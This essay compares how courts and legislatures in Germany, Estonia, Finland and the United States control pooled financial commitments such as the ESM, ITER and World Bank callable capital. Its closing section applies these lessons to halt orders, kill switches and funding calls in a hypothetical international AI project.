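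On 12 September the Federal Constitutional Court refused to stop ratification but attached two conditions. The first settled the uncertainty about Articles 8(5) and 25(2) by requiring that no provision of the treaty oblige Germany to pay more than its 190.0248 billion euros unless the German representative agreed. The second was that the treaty's confidentiality rules, which make the fund's archives inviolable and bind its staff and board members to professional secrecy, must not prevent the Bundestag and the Bundesrat from being fully informed. In June the court had already found that the government had given the Bundestag too little information, and too late, while negotiating the treaty.

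The court wanted both points to hold under international law, so a statement by the German government alone would not have been enough. The members therefore adopted a joint declaration. Germany ratified the treaty on 27 September, and it entered into force the same day, about two months later than planned.

The German statute on the fund already contained detailed rules on how the Bundestag would use its influence. The whole chamber must approve a decision in principle to help a country, and then the loan agreement and its conditions. Without that approval, the German representative must attend the meeting and vote no, because an abstention does not prevent a unanimous decision under the treaty. The budget committee must approve any capital call under Article 9(1), which Germany can block, but the statute requires no such approval for calls by the Managing Director, which Germany cannot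 block.

The Bundestag used these powers when Greece asked the ESM for help in the summer of 2015. It had to interrupt its recess for two special sessions within five weeks, one in July to approve negotiations and one in August to approve a loan of up to 86 billion euros.

### 2014: Germany must be able to pay

The September 2012 ruling dealt only with requests for an injunction. The court gave its final judgment on the treaty on 18 March 2014 and again rejected the complaints. But it added that the Bundestag must arrange the budget so that Germany can always meet capital calls fully and on time.

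The judges insist on prompt payment to protect parliament's control of the budget. Under Article 4(8), a member that misses a payment loses all its votes until it pays. The other members could then grant loans without Germany, and losses on those loans could lead to further calls on German money. The Bundestag influences the fund only through the German representative's vote, so it would lose control if that vote were suspended.

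The court allowed the legislature to judge how likely a call is and budget for what it can reasonably expect, provided Germany could still pay an unexpected call in time. The government therefore does not have to hold 168 billion euros in cash.

### Why the cap matters

In *Constitutionality of the European Stability Mechanism in Estonia* (2013), Ginter, an Estonian law professor who gave evidence to his country's supreme court, describes four types of financial commitment. They are a fixed payment already in the budget, a small unforeseeable payment, a large unforeseeable payment with a cap, and an unforeseeable payment without a cap. The ESM belongs to the third type. Nobody can predict when a call will come or how large it will be, but members of parliament know the maximum when they vote. Germany's maximum was about three fifths of what its federal government spent in 2012. Voters can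 hold their representatives responsible for accepting a risk of that size, which would be hard if the amount depended on decisions that foreign governments had yet to make.

The cap would be a less convincing safeguard if the fund could lend up to it without Germany's consent, but Germany can veto every loan. A call to cover losses normally follows from a bad loan, so although the Bundestag cannot stop the Managing Director's call, it has had a chance to refuse the loan that caused it. The oil agreement offers no such earlier chance, because no member controls whether a war or revolution cuts off supplies. The court also accepts that a general approval of a sum can cover a later payment, whereas it requires a separate vote on each armed deployment.

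Parliament's control is still incomplete. A borrower can default years after receiving a loan, and repayment depends mostly on the borrower's government. German payments therefore depend partly on other states' conduct, which the 2011 judgment warned against. The cap limits Germany's possible losses but does not remove this dependence.

The court has also never named a sum that would be too high. According to the passages Ginter quotes, the constitution would set a ceiling only if payments went beyond restricting budget autonomy and left it "effectively failed" for an appreciable time. The German government had argued that refusing to join the fund might cause even greater damage. The judges noted that economists disputed this but did not find it evidently wrong. Their test therefore mainly requires the Bundestag to know and approve the sum, and leaves its size as a political decision.

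### The emergency vote

Loans from the ESM normally need a unanimous decision. Under Article 4(4), however, 85 percent of the votes cast is enough if the European Commission and the ECB both conclude that failure to act urgently would threaten the euro area's economic and financial sustainability. The fund must then move some money into a special reserve to cover the loan's risks.

Governments had recently seen that a single small country could hold up emergency measures. In October 2011 the parliament of Slovakia, whose share in the future ESM was less than one percent, voted down an expansion of the temporary rescue fund that all the other euro countries had approved. It approved the expansion two days later, but only after the government had agreed to early elections.

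Any country with more than 15 percent of the votes can block an emergency loan by itself, and only Germany, France and Italy hold that much. The emergency procedure therefore leaves the Bundestag's control intact. Small countries would have to act together to block a loan. Under the original shares, the six largest members had 86.5 percent and could outvote the other eleven. The same six now have 84.5 percent, so if every member votes they need a seventh, and Estonia, with a quarter of one percent, would not be enough.

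The emergency vote covers only decisions on financial help. Finance ministers must still agree unanimously to call capital under Article 9(1) or to raise the total capital, and an increase takes effect only after each member has completed its national procedures. The emergency vote can therefore expose Estonia to losses on a loan it opposed, but it can't raise Estonia's maximum liability.

### Estonia upholds the clause by one vote

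Estonia's Chancellor of Justice, Indrek Teder, whose office checks whether laws are constitutional, challenged Article 4(4) in March 2012, before the parliament (the Riigikogu) had voted on the treaty. Estonia's maximum contribution to the fund was 1.302 billion euros, about 8.5 percent of its annual economic output, compared with about 108 million euros for the International Monetary Fund. Teder argued that because the sum was so large, the Riigikogu had to be able to influence the terms of each loan, which it could do only if Estonia had a veto. He also doubted that the procedure would save time, because it required Germany's vote, and the Bundestag had to approve that vote first.

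Ten of the Estonian Supreme Court's nineteen judges ruled against Teder on 12 July 2012. The court accepted that the clause interfered with the Riigikogu's power over the budget, including that of future parliaments. But it held that the interference was proportionate, meaning it served a legitimate purpose, was necessary for that purpose and did not harm other constitutional values too much.

The majority agreed that the emergency vote might be no faster than a unanimous one, because governments seek their parliaments' approval at the same time. The emergency vote was meant to let the fund act when a few members could not decide or did not want to help. This purpose mattered constitutionally because Estonia uses the euro. A collapse of the currency area would damage trade and tax revenue, and the state needs revenue to protect people's rights and pay for social security.

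With a share of 0.186 percent, Estonia would gain a veto only if the voting threshold were above 99.814 percent. In practice this meant unanimity, which would have defeated the purpose of an emergency vote. Ginter replies that the court overlooked an alternative that would have done less harm to the Riigikogu. The European Union already used a rule that requires support from a minimum number of countries as well as a large share of the population. A similar rule would have given the smaller members more influence without giving each of them a veto.

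The judges also thought the burden was less serious than it looked. The treaty set a maximum, which the Riigikogu would accept or reject when it voted on ratification. The fund publishes audited accounts, so a call for money should not come as a complete surprise, and the fund was unlikely to demand the full amount at once. The Riigikogu would also remain free to decide how to raise the money.

Six dissenting judges rejected this last point. They argued that once Estonia had ratified, it would have to pay regardless of where the money came from, and could not spend that money on its own residents. They complained that the court had rushed the most important constitutional case in its history and had seen no proper analysis of the risks or of the benefits of the emergency vote. They also doubted that Estonia could count on help in return, since an Estonian crisis would hardly threaten the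 whole euro area.

The other three dissenters thought judges should not be balancing the question at all. Tambet Tampuu argued that transferring the Riigikogu's budget powers changed the foundations of the constitution and needed a referendum. Jaak Luik recalled how Estonia lost its independence in 1940 through decrees that its president had the formal power to issue, and concluded that the constitution forbids even a partial surrender of sovereignty. Jüri Ilvest wrote that a parliament cannot give up some sovereignty and hope that the next parliament will negotiate its return. A tenth judge, Villu Kõve, voted with the majority but was not convinced that the cap would hold.

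Kõve's doubt was reasonable, as the German court showed two months later when it insisted on a binding declaration about the same articles. The Estonian majority had read the treaty as setting a firm cap. Because all the members made the declaration, it also gave Estonia a safeguard that its own court had not demanded. Many Estonian politicians were no better informed than the majority. Ginter counted 25 uses of "I suppose" in answers to questions from members of parliament during the first reading of the ratification bill.

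The German and Estonian rulings are hard to reconcile in principle. The German judges allowed the fund because the Bundestag kept control over its decisions, while the Estonian judges accepted a loss of control because the fund was important enough. If Germany had held 0.186 percent of the votes, its court, following its 2011 reasoning, would probably have rejected the emergency clause or at least demanded a much lower cap. In Estonia, a sufficiently serious danger can justify giving up a veto, as long as parliament has approved the maximum.

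The Estonian court suggested that allowing only the European affairs committee to instruct the Estonian representative might weaken the Riigikogu's powers if the full chamber had no legal way to take a position. The German court had objected to the panel of nine for a similar reason.

### Finland objects before signing

Finland relies mainly on its parliament's Constitutional Law Committee to decide whether bills and treaties are compatible with the constitution. The committee examined the emergency vote while governments were still negotiating it, and objected in December 2011 that a majority of other countries could commit Finnish money against Finland's will. It said this conflicted with the country's sovereignty and with parliament's power over the budget. On that view, the treaty would have needed a two-thirds majority in parliament, which the government could not count on. When euro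 area leaders endorsed the 85 percent rule that month, Finland reserved its position.

The Finnish government then sought assurances that an emergency vote could not increase what Finland owed. The final text still required unanimity for capital increases and for capital calls by the finance ministers, and it added the special reserve for emergency loans. In 2012 the committee accepted that an ordinary majority could approve the treaty. Finland's original share of 1.7974 percent put its maximum liability at about 12.6 billion euros, and the committee did not think this would prevent the state from meeting its constitutional duties.

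Timing greatly affected what each country could achieve. Finland objected while the other governments could still change the clause. In Estonia, Teder wrote to the finance minister on 26 January 2012. The minister replied on 1 February, and the government signed the treaty the next day. By the time Teder went to court, a ruling in his favour would have forced Estonia to renegotiate a treaty that 17 countries had signed or to stay out of the fund.

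### Joint borrowing and the amended treaty

In response to the pandemic, the European Union's governments agreed in 2020 that the Commission could borrow up to 750 billion euros, in 2018 prices, for a recovery fund. More than half would go to member states as grants. The Union would repay the debt from its budget by 2058. If that budget ran short, the Commission could ask member states for extra money, up to a fixed percentage of national income, and could ask some of them to cover others' shares temporarily.

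The Bundestag approved the plan in March 2021. The Federal Constitutional Court ordered the Federal President not to sign the law while it considered a complaint from more than 2,200 citizens. It lifted this order on 15 April. On a preliminary view, it did not think a violation highly likely, and it feared that a long delay would undermine the fund's purpose of helping economies recover from the pandemic.

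On 6 December 2022 the court rejected the complaints. It had doubts about parts of the plan's basis in EU law but found no obvious breach. It also found no violation of overall budgetary responsibility, because the borrowing had a maximum, an end date and a specified purpose. Judge Peter Müller dissented. He thought the majority had dismissed serious doubts instead of referring them to the European Court of Justice, and warned that the plan could become a model for permanent joint debt.

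The ruling allowed the Bundestag a looser form of control than it has over the ESM. The Bundestag does not vote on each payment from the recovery fund, and countries do not repay the grants they receive. Germany's risk depends on whether other members keep paying into the EU budget over several decades. Because there is no later vote, the cap and the time limit matter even more here.

A second decision, from October 2022, concerned changes to the ESM itself. Its members had signed an amendment in 2021, and the consolidated text from the European Stability Mechanism (2021) shows how the treaty would read with it. The most important change would let the ESM lend up to 68 billion euros to the fund that Europe uses to wind up failing banks. Several members of the Bundestag argued that Germany needed a two-thirds majority to approve the amendment. The court dismissed their complaint as inadmissible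 because they had not shown that the amendment transferred sovereign powers. The amendment would give the ESM a new task but leave Germany's maximum contribution unchanged.

It has not taken effect, because every member must ratify it and Italy's lower house voted against ratification in December 2023. The 2026 treaty text still contains no such lending facility. Even after a court in one country clears a commitment, another country's parliament can block it.

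### Did the court go too far?

Many German legal scholars have objected that the judges in these cases turned citizens' right to vote under the Basic Law into a right to challenge almost any important European treaty. The Federal Constitutional Court acknowledged in 2011 that scholars had made this criticism since its 1993 judgment on the treaty that created the euro. The judges answered that voters must be able to defend themselves if parliament gives away the core of its powers, because no later election could restore them.

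Another objection is that the court protects the Bundestag against its own decisions, since the members who approved the ESM by a two-thirds majority understood what they were approving and had not asked for protection. Some of the court's judges shared this concern. In January 2014 Gertrude Lübbe-Wolff dissented when the court took up a challenge to the ECB's plan to buy government bonds, warning that judges who try to secure the rule of law can exceed their own powers. The conflict sharpened in May 2020, when the court declared that an ECB bond-buying programme and a European Court of Justice ruling upholding it had gone beyond the EU's powers. The Commission opened proceedings against Germany but later dropped them.

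Defenders reply that the court never blocked a rescue. It upheld the aid to Greece, the temporary fund, the ESM and the recovery fund. Even the bond-buying programme continued after the ECB provided a fuller justification. The judges have repeatedly deferred to the legislature on economic questions, including how much risk the country can bear.

The reply is correct but understates the court's influence. The 2012 proceedings delayed the ESM during a severe crisis, and governments designed later commitments knowing that German judges would look for a cap. Some of the complainants think the record proves the opposite: the court announces strict limits and then finds every new plan within them. Their criticism has some force on the size of commitments, because the limit is so high that no plan has come near it. It is weaker on procedure, because the court obliged the government to obtain the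 budget committee's consent, took most emergency decisions away from the panel of nine and made 17 countries confirm what Germany owed.

The ESM has apparently never had to call capital to cover a loss, so its members' promise to pay for losses within seven days is untested. The ESM has lent to Spain, Cyprus and Greece without a default, and its members have not used the emergency vote. Nobody knows whether a parliament that opposed a loan would let its government pay on time.

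## The US spending power and joint projects: ITER, the Space Station and the World Bank

The United States, unlike the members of the euro rescue fund, has already failed to pay a promised share of a joint project. In November 2006 it agreed with six partners to build ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. Thirteen months later Congress removed the American contribution for the year, and officials who wanted to pay had no lawful way to do so. The Constitution lets Congress refuse such money, but it also lets Congress commit money years ahead. Congress has done this for the World Bank, though it has appropriated less than a sixth of what the United States would owe if the bank demanded the full amount.

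### No payment without a law

Under the Constitution's Appropriations Clause, officials may draw money from the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law." A treaty, which requires only the president and two thirds of the Senate, doesn't count as such a law. The D.C. Circuit explained why in *Edwards v. Carter* (1978), after sixty members of the House of Representatives sued to stop President Jimmy Carter from transferring the Panama Canal to Panama by treaty without a House vote. They lost because the Constitution gives Congress power over federal property but doesn't make that power exclusive, so a treaty can transfer property too. The court contrasted this with spending, for which the Constitution provides only one method, and called a law appropriating the money "indispensable." The court didn't need the point about spending to decide the case, but it agrees with the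 older rulings on treaties that require payment.

The Antideficiency Act applies the same rule to individual officials. *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*, a Congressional Research Service report (Stiff 2020), traces the Act to a nineteenth-century habit called the coercive deficiency. An agency would use up its yearly budget early and ask for more, and Congress had to pay or let the work stop. In 1843 a congressman complained that the Navy had received $1 million for certain purposes and had hired enough workers to exhaust $2 million. The Act now forbids officials to commit more than the available appropriation. It also forbids them to commit the government to pay before Congress has appropriated the money, unless a law authorizes it. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, notes in *Antideficiency Act Background* that violators face administrative and penal sanctions.

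If an American diplomat promised unconditionally to pay a joint project on demand, Congress would have to provide the money or put the country in default, which is much the same problem the Navy created. The exception for commitments that a law authorizes might offer a way around this, since a ratified treaty is also federal law. But even if a court accepted that a treaty could authorize the commitment, the Treasury would still need an appropriation to pay.

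### Appropriations that do not expire

Congress funds most agencies one year at a time, but the Constitution doesn't generally require this. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024) concerned a financial regulator that doesn't have to ask Congress for an annual budget. Its director decides how much it reasonably needs and draws the money from the Federal Reserve's earnings. The law capped the amount at 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, which came to about $734 million in 2022. Payday lenders seeking to overturn one of the regulator's rules argued that this funding arrangement was not an appropriation.

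The Court disagreed by seven votes to two, holding that an appropriation only has to identify a source of public money and the purposes for which officials may spend it. The first Congress had let the Post Office and the customs service fund themselves indefinitely from what they collected, and early appropriations often set only a maximum. The Constitution limits money for armies to two years at a time, which suggests that other appropriations can last longer. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, objected that on this reading Congress could let the executive draw as much as it wanted from a named source forever.

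Under the ruling, Congress could authorize the Treasury to pay a joint project whenever the project requested money, up to a maximum, for as long as the project lasted. A standing promise to pay for troops would be harder to make because of the two-year limit. The Court considered only the Appropriations Clause, so if an international body set the amount, opponents could still invoke the non-delegation doctrine.

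A standing appropriation continues if Congress does nothing. Either chamber can stop annual funding by refusing to pass a bill, but stopping standing funding requires a new law, which both chambers must pass and the president can veto. Congress can still reduce standing funding, as it did in 2025 when it cut the regulator's cap from 12 percent to 6.5 percent.

### The Space Station's funding clause

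Governments that build something together often write these limits into the agreement. The 1998 International Space Station agreement joins the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and members of the European Space Agency. Its funding article, reproduced in *Article 15 Funding* by Japan's space agency, JAXA, makes each partner's financial obligations "subject to its funding procedures and the availability of appropriated funds." The partners promise their "best efforts" to obtain the money. If funding problems might prevent a partner from fulfilling its responsibilities, its space agency must notify and consult the other agencies.

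This wording avoids the conflict between international and national law that arose over consular rights. If Congress refuses the money, the United States hasn't broken its promise, provided the administration genuinely tried to get it. But the other partners can't demand payment, so the clause protects the government from a breach by weakening the commitment.

In June 1993 the House came within one vote of cancelling the space station, 216 to 215, although the United States had signed an agreement with Europe, Japan and Canada in 1988. The partners reduced this risk partly by exchanging as little money as possible. Under the 1998 agreement, each partner bears the cost of its own responsibilities, and partners can settle shared operating costs through services or barter. Europe, for example, covered much of its share by flying cargo to the station. A partner that contributes equipment still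 depends on its legislature for funding, but it spends most of the money at home, where the work has political supporters.

### ITER loses a year's money

The United States left ITER in 1998 because of concerns about its cost and management. It rejoined the negotiations in 2003 and signed the agreement on 21 November 2006 with China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and Russia, according to the American Institute of Physics (2006). A 2005 law, as printed in the U.S. Code (2014), barred federal spending on ITER's construction until Congress had received reports on its management and cost and had held the agreement for 120 days.

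American law on ITER also has a counterpart to the Space Station's funding clause. The current statute, as published by FindLaw, authorizes the United States to take part as agreed with its partners, and authorizes funding for ITER "out of funds authorized to be appropriated" for fusion research. In American budget law, authorizing an appropriation only permits a later one, so the statute approves the project without providing any money for it.

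In early 2007 President George W. Bush requested $160 million for ITER for fiscal year 2008, which began that October. The American Institute of Physics reported that the House and Senate spending bills both included the full amount. Bush and the Democrats who controlled Congress then fought over total spending, and Bush refused to raise the ceiling. In December, lawmakers hurriedly cut the bills to fit under it, and presidential priorities in the physical sciences suffered most. The final text provided "$0 for the U.S. contribution to ITER" and $10,724,000 for related research. The whole American commitment was then $1.1 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *US suspends financial participation in Iter*.

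Congress often lets an agency move money between programs funded by the same lump-sum appropriation. But it barred the Energy Department from using money from its other fusion programs to restore the ITER contribution. The department could look elsewhere in its budget only with the approval of congressional committees, according to Physics Today's *Increased funding for physical sciences evaporates after budget showdown* (2008). A senior department official told ITER's director general that the United States was "forced to defer" its cash contribution. The United States also postponed some design work and dropped plans to buy some components that took a long time to make.

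Construction suffered little, since ITER was just starting and didn't need the money that year. The partners reacted mildly in public. A European Commission spokeswoman said the EU trusted the United States to find a way to honor its commitment. Several senators asked for emergency funds to keep the country's commitments, and in February 2009 congressional negotiators agreed on $124 million for that fiscal year. *U.S. Set to Receive ITER Funding* (2009) called this the first major infusion of money for the American share of construction, and reported that the American team had struggled for two years to keep a minimal staff.

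ITER lost its funding in a dispute about something else, without anyone in Congress having to vote against the project. The administration supported it, and both chambers' committees had agreed to fund it. Any promise that depends on annual appropriations carries the same risk every year it lasts.

According to the American Institute of Physics, both chambers of Congress approved ITER as a congressional-executive agreement, which binds the country internationally, and a member that withdraws still owes its share of the construction cost. An Energy Department report estimated that withdrawal could cost the United States more than $2 billion, but it did not treat payment as certain. It warned that leaving without paying would make the country look unreliable to future partners. The United States has stayed in ITER. By 2023 it had contributed over $2.9 billion, adjusted for inflation, according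 to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER*, and Congress provided another $240 million for 2024.

### Europe's shortfall

The European Union also had trouble paying for ITER, although it hosts the reactor and wanted it most. By 2010 the EU's expected share of construction costs had risen from about 2.7 billion euros to more than 7 billion. The EU plans its spending in seven-year budgets with a ceiling for each broad area, and member governments had set the ceilings for 2007 to 2013 before they knew about the increase. In July 2010 they capped the EU's contribution at 6.6 billion euros, in 2008 prices, but they still had to find about 1.4 billion of the money ITER needed for 2012 and 2013.

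The EU didn't agree on how to fund the increase until December 2011. Governments didn't want to pay more into the EU budget, and members of the European Parliament didn't want ITER to take money from other research. They agreed on about 1.3 billion euros, most of it from unused room under the budget ceilings for other areas. The EU's multi-year budget had protected ITER from the yearly disputes that hurt it in Washington, but made an unexpected increase harder to fund.

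In July 2024 ITER announced a further $5.2 billion in costs and said that the reactor would not be fully operational until 2039. Legislators who approve a share of a project's cost without setting a maximum can't know how much money they have committed.

### The World Bank's callable capital

Congress has made a much larger promise, with a firm maximum, to the World Bank. The bank's main lending institution, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), borrows from investors and lends to governments. Its members have paid in $22 billion of capital and promised another $296 billion if the IBRD needs it to repay its debts, according to the World Bank's *IBRD Callable Capital* (2024). The US share of that promise is $49.2 billion.

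In the Bretton Woods Agreements Act of 1945, Congress approved American membership in the IBRD, and it must authorize each increase in the US capital subscription. Until 1981 it usually appropriated the callable part at the same time, although nobody expected to spend it. The Treasury can still use $7.66 billion of this money to meet a call by the IBRD. Since 1981 Congress has instead passed "program limitations", which let the Treasury subscribe to a stated amount of callable capital. The United States takes on the obligation when it subscribes, but the Treasury can't pay until Congress passes another law.

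The bank must first use its special reserve, its surplus and other available funds. Its executive directors, who represent the member countries, could then call capital by a majority of votes. The United States, with about a sixth of the capital, couldn't block a call alone. The directors decided in 1947 that the bank may call capital before it runs out of money, and must do so if it could not otherwise repay its debts. This gives governments more warning than the seven days that the euro rescue fund allows for its most urgent calls.

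The White House budget office would release the appropriated part in a day or two, and the Treasury could pay it within days. For the rest, the administration could send Congress an emergency request within days but would then have to wait for a vote. If every member paid in proportion to its shares, the existing appropriation would cover the American part of calls totaling about $46 billion.

Other countries' procedures vary widely, as these examples from the World Bank's survey show.

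| Country | Callable capital at the IBRD | Does parliament still have to approve payment? | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, appropriated part | $7.66 billion | No | A few days |
| United States, remainder | About $41.5 billion | Yes | Depends on Congress |
| China | $17.4 billion | Yes | About a year |
| Germany | $13.3 billion | Usually not, though the Bundestag's budget committee must receive notice of larger sums | One week to two months |
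| United Kingdom | $12.1 billion | In most cases | Two to three months |
| Denmark | $2.3 billion | No | A few days |

In total, members could pay at least $65 billion without further parliamentary approval, although some could pay their share only if it fit within their existing budget.

### How firm is the promise?

The World Bank (2024) published its review partly to answer credit rating agencies, which had asked how governments would respond to a call for capital. The review tested how a call might come about. In one scenario, the bank's three largest borrowers, with 23 percent of its loans, stopped paying at once. In another, five large borrowers with weak credit, holding 19 percent, stopped paying. Either would be nearly five times worse than anything in the bank's history. Even then, a call would come only if the bank's credit rating collapsed, it lost access to lenders and its efforts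 to recover failed. The bank concluded that a call was extremely unlikely and that members would have time to respond.

In April 2024, shareholder governments endorsed this work and reaffirmed their strong support for callable capital at the World Bank and four regional development banks (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Shareholder Statement on the MDB Callable Capital Exercise*, 2024). In a comment published by Japan's Ministry of Finance (2024), Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen added that the "full faith and credit of the United States" stood behind the American commitments.

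The same pledge backs US Treasury bonds, but Congress has permanently appropriated the money to pay bondholders, which it has not done for most callable capital. Yellen could truthfully describe the commitment as binding but could not promise how Congress would vote. Rating agencies can raise a development bank's rating because of its callable capital. Some reduce or remove this benefit if governments attach much less importance to the bank or borrowers stop giving it priority over other lenders, which are the conditions in which a call would be most likely.

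Congress would plausibly pay, because refusing would damage American credit and the other shareholders' trust, and a default by the World Bank would be far more visible than a missed payment to ITER. But several large borrowers would probably stop paying together only in a global crisis, when Congress would face many other demands for money. The bank has never made a call, so Congress's response is untested.

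### Ways to make a future payment firmer

Congress can make a payment more certain by appropriating money for several years or with no expiry date. The pre-1981 callable capital works this way. It cost nothing in the budget at the time, because budget officials count such money as spending only when the Treasury pays it out. Activities funded this way can generally continue during a government shutdown if they still have money. But Congress gives up its yearly chance to attach new conditions or withhold the money by doing nothing, although it can cancel unspent funds by passing a law.

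An appropriation also doesn't force a reluctant president to pay. A president who asks Congress to cancel funds may withhold them for 45 days while it considers the request. In August 2025 President Donald Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid, including dues to international organizations. He asked so late in the fiscal year that much of the money would expire before the 45 days ended. The Supreme Court let the administration withhold about $4 billion while a lawsuit continued. Money without an expiry date would not have lapsed this way.

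Paying into a reserve before an emergency protects partners from both Congress and the president, but only if the international body holds the money. Congress can still take back a reserve held in the US Treasury. The IBRD already uses the $3.7 billion that the United States has paid in as capital, and no later Congress can take it back by changing an American law. Paying in advance is the most expensive method, since taxpayers provide the full amount even if the emergency never comes. Congress also loses its main means of influencing the body, apart from the American vote inside it.

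With a statutory guarantee, Congress provides little or no money now but makes it harder to refuse payment later. In a 2010 health law, it promised payments to insurers that lost money in new insurance markets, then barred the responsible agency from using its main funds to pay them. In *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the money anyway. Stiff notes that Congress can create an obligation by statute without appropriating money for it. The insurers could sue for the payments, and the government pays such judgments from a permanent appropriation.

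An international project could not simply sue as the insurers did, because federal law generally keeps claims that depend on a treaty out of the court that heard their case. Congress would have to let the project sue there or permanently appropriate the guaranteed amount. A permanent appropriation would let the Treasury pay at once, but Congress would have accepted the whole risk in a single vote. Congress might also promise too easily, because a guarantee appears to cost nothing when members approve it. Denmark reduces this temptation by counting the expected loss on new callable capital as a cost in its budget. The United States does something similar for most federal loan guarantees. Agencies need an appropriation for the expected loss before they give the guarantee, and a permanent appropriation covers any losses above that amount.

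## Halt orders and funding triggers in a joint AI project

No group of states has set up a joint AI project, but researchers have drafted treaties that would let an international body stop AI training at short notice. These drafts cover computing limits and inspections in much more detail than whether a member's constitution would let it comply. The cases on troops, sanctions, oil and bailouts suggest that members could fairly easily agree to halt the project's own computers. Germany and the United States would both need new statutes before they could reliably stop private firms. Their funding would be certain only up to limits their legislatures had approved in advance.

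### What the proposals would let a treaty body do

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that expects AI much smarter than humans to cause human extinction if built with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025; also published in the proceedings of the IASEAI AI safety conference, July 2026) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban the largest training runs. The treaty would restrain AI development everywhere and does not set up a joint project, but such a project would need similar emergency powers.

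The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in 2025. American and Chinese inspectors must approve in writing any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. A technical body may then pause an approved run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors." The pause lasts until the body considers it safe to continue.

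The head of the technical body, the Director-General, can also change the limits at once if waiting would pose a security risk. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto, and it can amend the treaty without the consent of the treaty's other members. Council members fund the regular budget in shares that the Council sets. As a last resort, any member may take "protective actions" against a state or company that is trying to build superintelligence. These include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware.

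The draft by Scher and colleagues obliges each member to pass statutes that punish banned research, and they cite the American laws that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol. They also suggest that the US government could take over chips if it compensated the owners. They don't discuss the Senate's consent, the non-delegation doctrine or who in each country would decide on a military strike.

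Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a joint project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. It models the project on Intelsat, an organization that governments founded in the 1960s to run communications satellites together. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members.

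Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, and the leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches in the project's data centers. Members would agree that nobody may train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project without its approval. The project could change that limit, and the United States could apparently do so alone, because the change is not on Forethought's list of major decisions. The project would raise money by selling shares in stages and could not demand more money from existing members. The note, which Forethought calls work in progress, does not discuss members' domestic law.

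Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a third plan, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. A network of national AI safety institutes would audit developers above a computing threshold and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The paper concentrates on thresholds, audits and verification, and largely omits constitutional law. "Unacceptable" is a much vaguer trigger than a FLOP threshold, because an institute applying it has to decide how much danger the public should tolerate.

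### A hypothetical emergency

The following case is hypothetical. Germany, the United States and several other countries have ratified a treaty that creates a joint AI project with its own data center. An annex lists tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets the score at which a model counts as dangerous. The project's safety agency finds that a new model has passed that score, and it takes three steps:

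- It stops all work on the model in the project's own data center for 30 days.
- It calls on members to impose the same halt on private firms that are training comparable models.
- It demands extra payments within 14 days, for security and safety research.

| | Pledged | Already provided | Not yet provided | Amount of the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | €8 billion | €2 billion paid in | €6 billion callable | €1.5 billion |
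| United States | $10 billion | $4 billion appropriated | $6 billion without an appropriation | $2 billion |

### The project's own computers

The first step raises few constitutional problems, because the agency is instructing the project's own staff. In Germany, the statute approving the treaty should cover a power to stop machines the members jointly own. The Bundestag votes on each armed deployment because soldiers may be drawn into fighting, and switching off a data center carries no such risk. The American government would not have to issue any orders or spend money that Congress had not provided.

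Ownership could complicate a halt order. Forethought proposes that the project contract development out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The contract would then need to require the company to stop when ordered and specify who pays for idle chips. If the US government owned the data center, an international agency would be giving orders to federal employees, and the President would have to tell them to comply. The members could avoid this problem by having the project itself own or lease the machines.

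The kill switches would work even if the law failed, because the German chancellor could stop a data center in Texas without waiting for an American court or agency. Forethought therefore wants them as a guard against the United States seizing the project once it has built AGI. A German statute should still specify who may use the switch and on what grounds, since a chancellor who used it without cause could do great damage to the other members.

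### Private firms in Germany

A private firm in Germany has not agreed to the halt, so someone needs legal power to impose it. The Bundestag could give that power to a German authority, as it did for oil in the Energy Security Act, and the agency's finding would then trigger a German order. If the statute named the treaty, the tests, the score and the 30-day limit, it would probably meet Article 80(1)'s requirements on content, purpose and extent.

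The Bundestag could also let the agency's order bind German firms directly. Article 80(1) of the Basic Law does not allow this, but under Article 24(1) the Federation "may, by a law, transfer sovereign powers to international organisations." Germany then gives up its exclusive claim to exercise public authority on its territory and lets the organization's decisions apply there. Such a law needs only an ordinary majority in the Bundestag. Transfers to the European Union fall under Article 23, which also requires the Bundesrat's consent and sometimes a two-thirds majority.

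Germany has used Article 24(1) for the European Patent Organisation, whose office grants patents that take effect in Germany without a German official deciding on them. The provision has also supported an arrangement closer to an emergency power, the stationing of American nuclear missiles whose use the US President would have decided. In 1984 the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed a case by the Greens against the stationing, holding that the statutes by which parliament had approved Germany's place in NATO already covered any transfer of power.

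Article 24(1) has limits, though. In 1974 the court held that a transfer may not change the basic structure of the constitution. In 1986 it agreed not to review the European Community's legislation against German fundamental rights as long as Community courts gave essentially equivalent protection. It has applied a similar idea to other organizations, and in 2022 it dismissed complaints that the patent office's boards of appeal were not independent enough, partly because the organization had since reformed them. The AI agency would therefore need something like a tribunal where a halted firm could challenge the finding. The European Court of Justice reached much the same conclusion about people on the Security Council's sanctions list.

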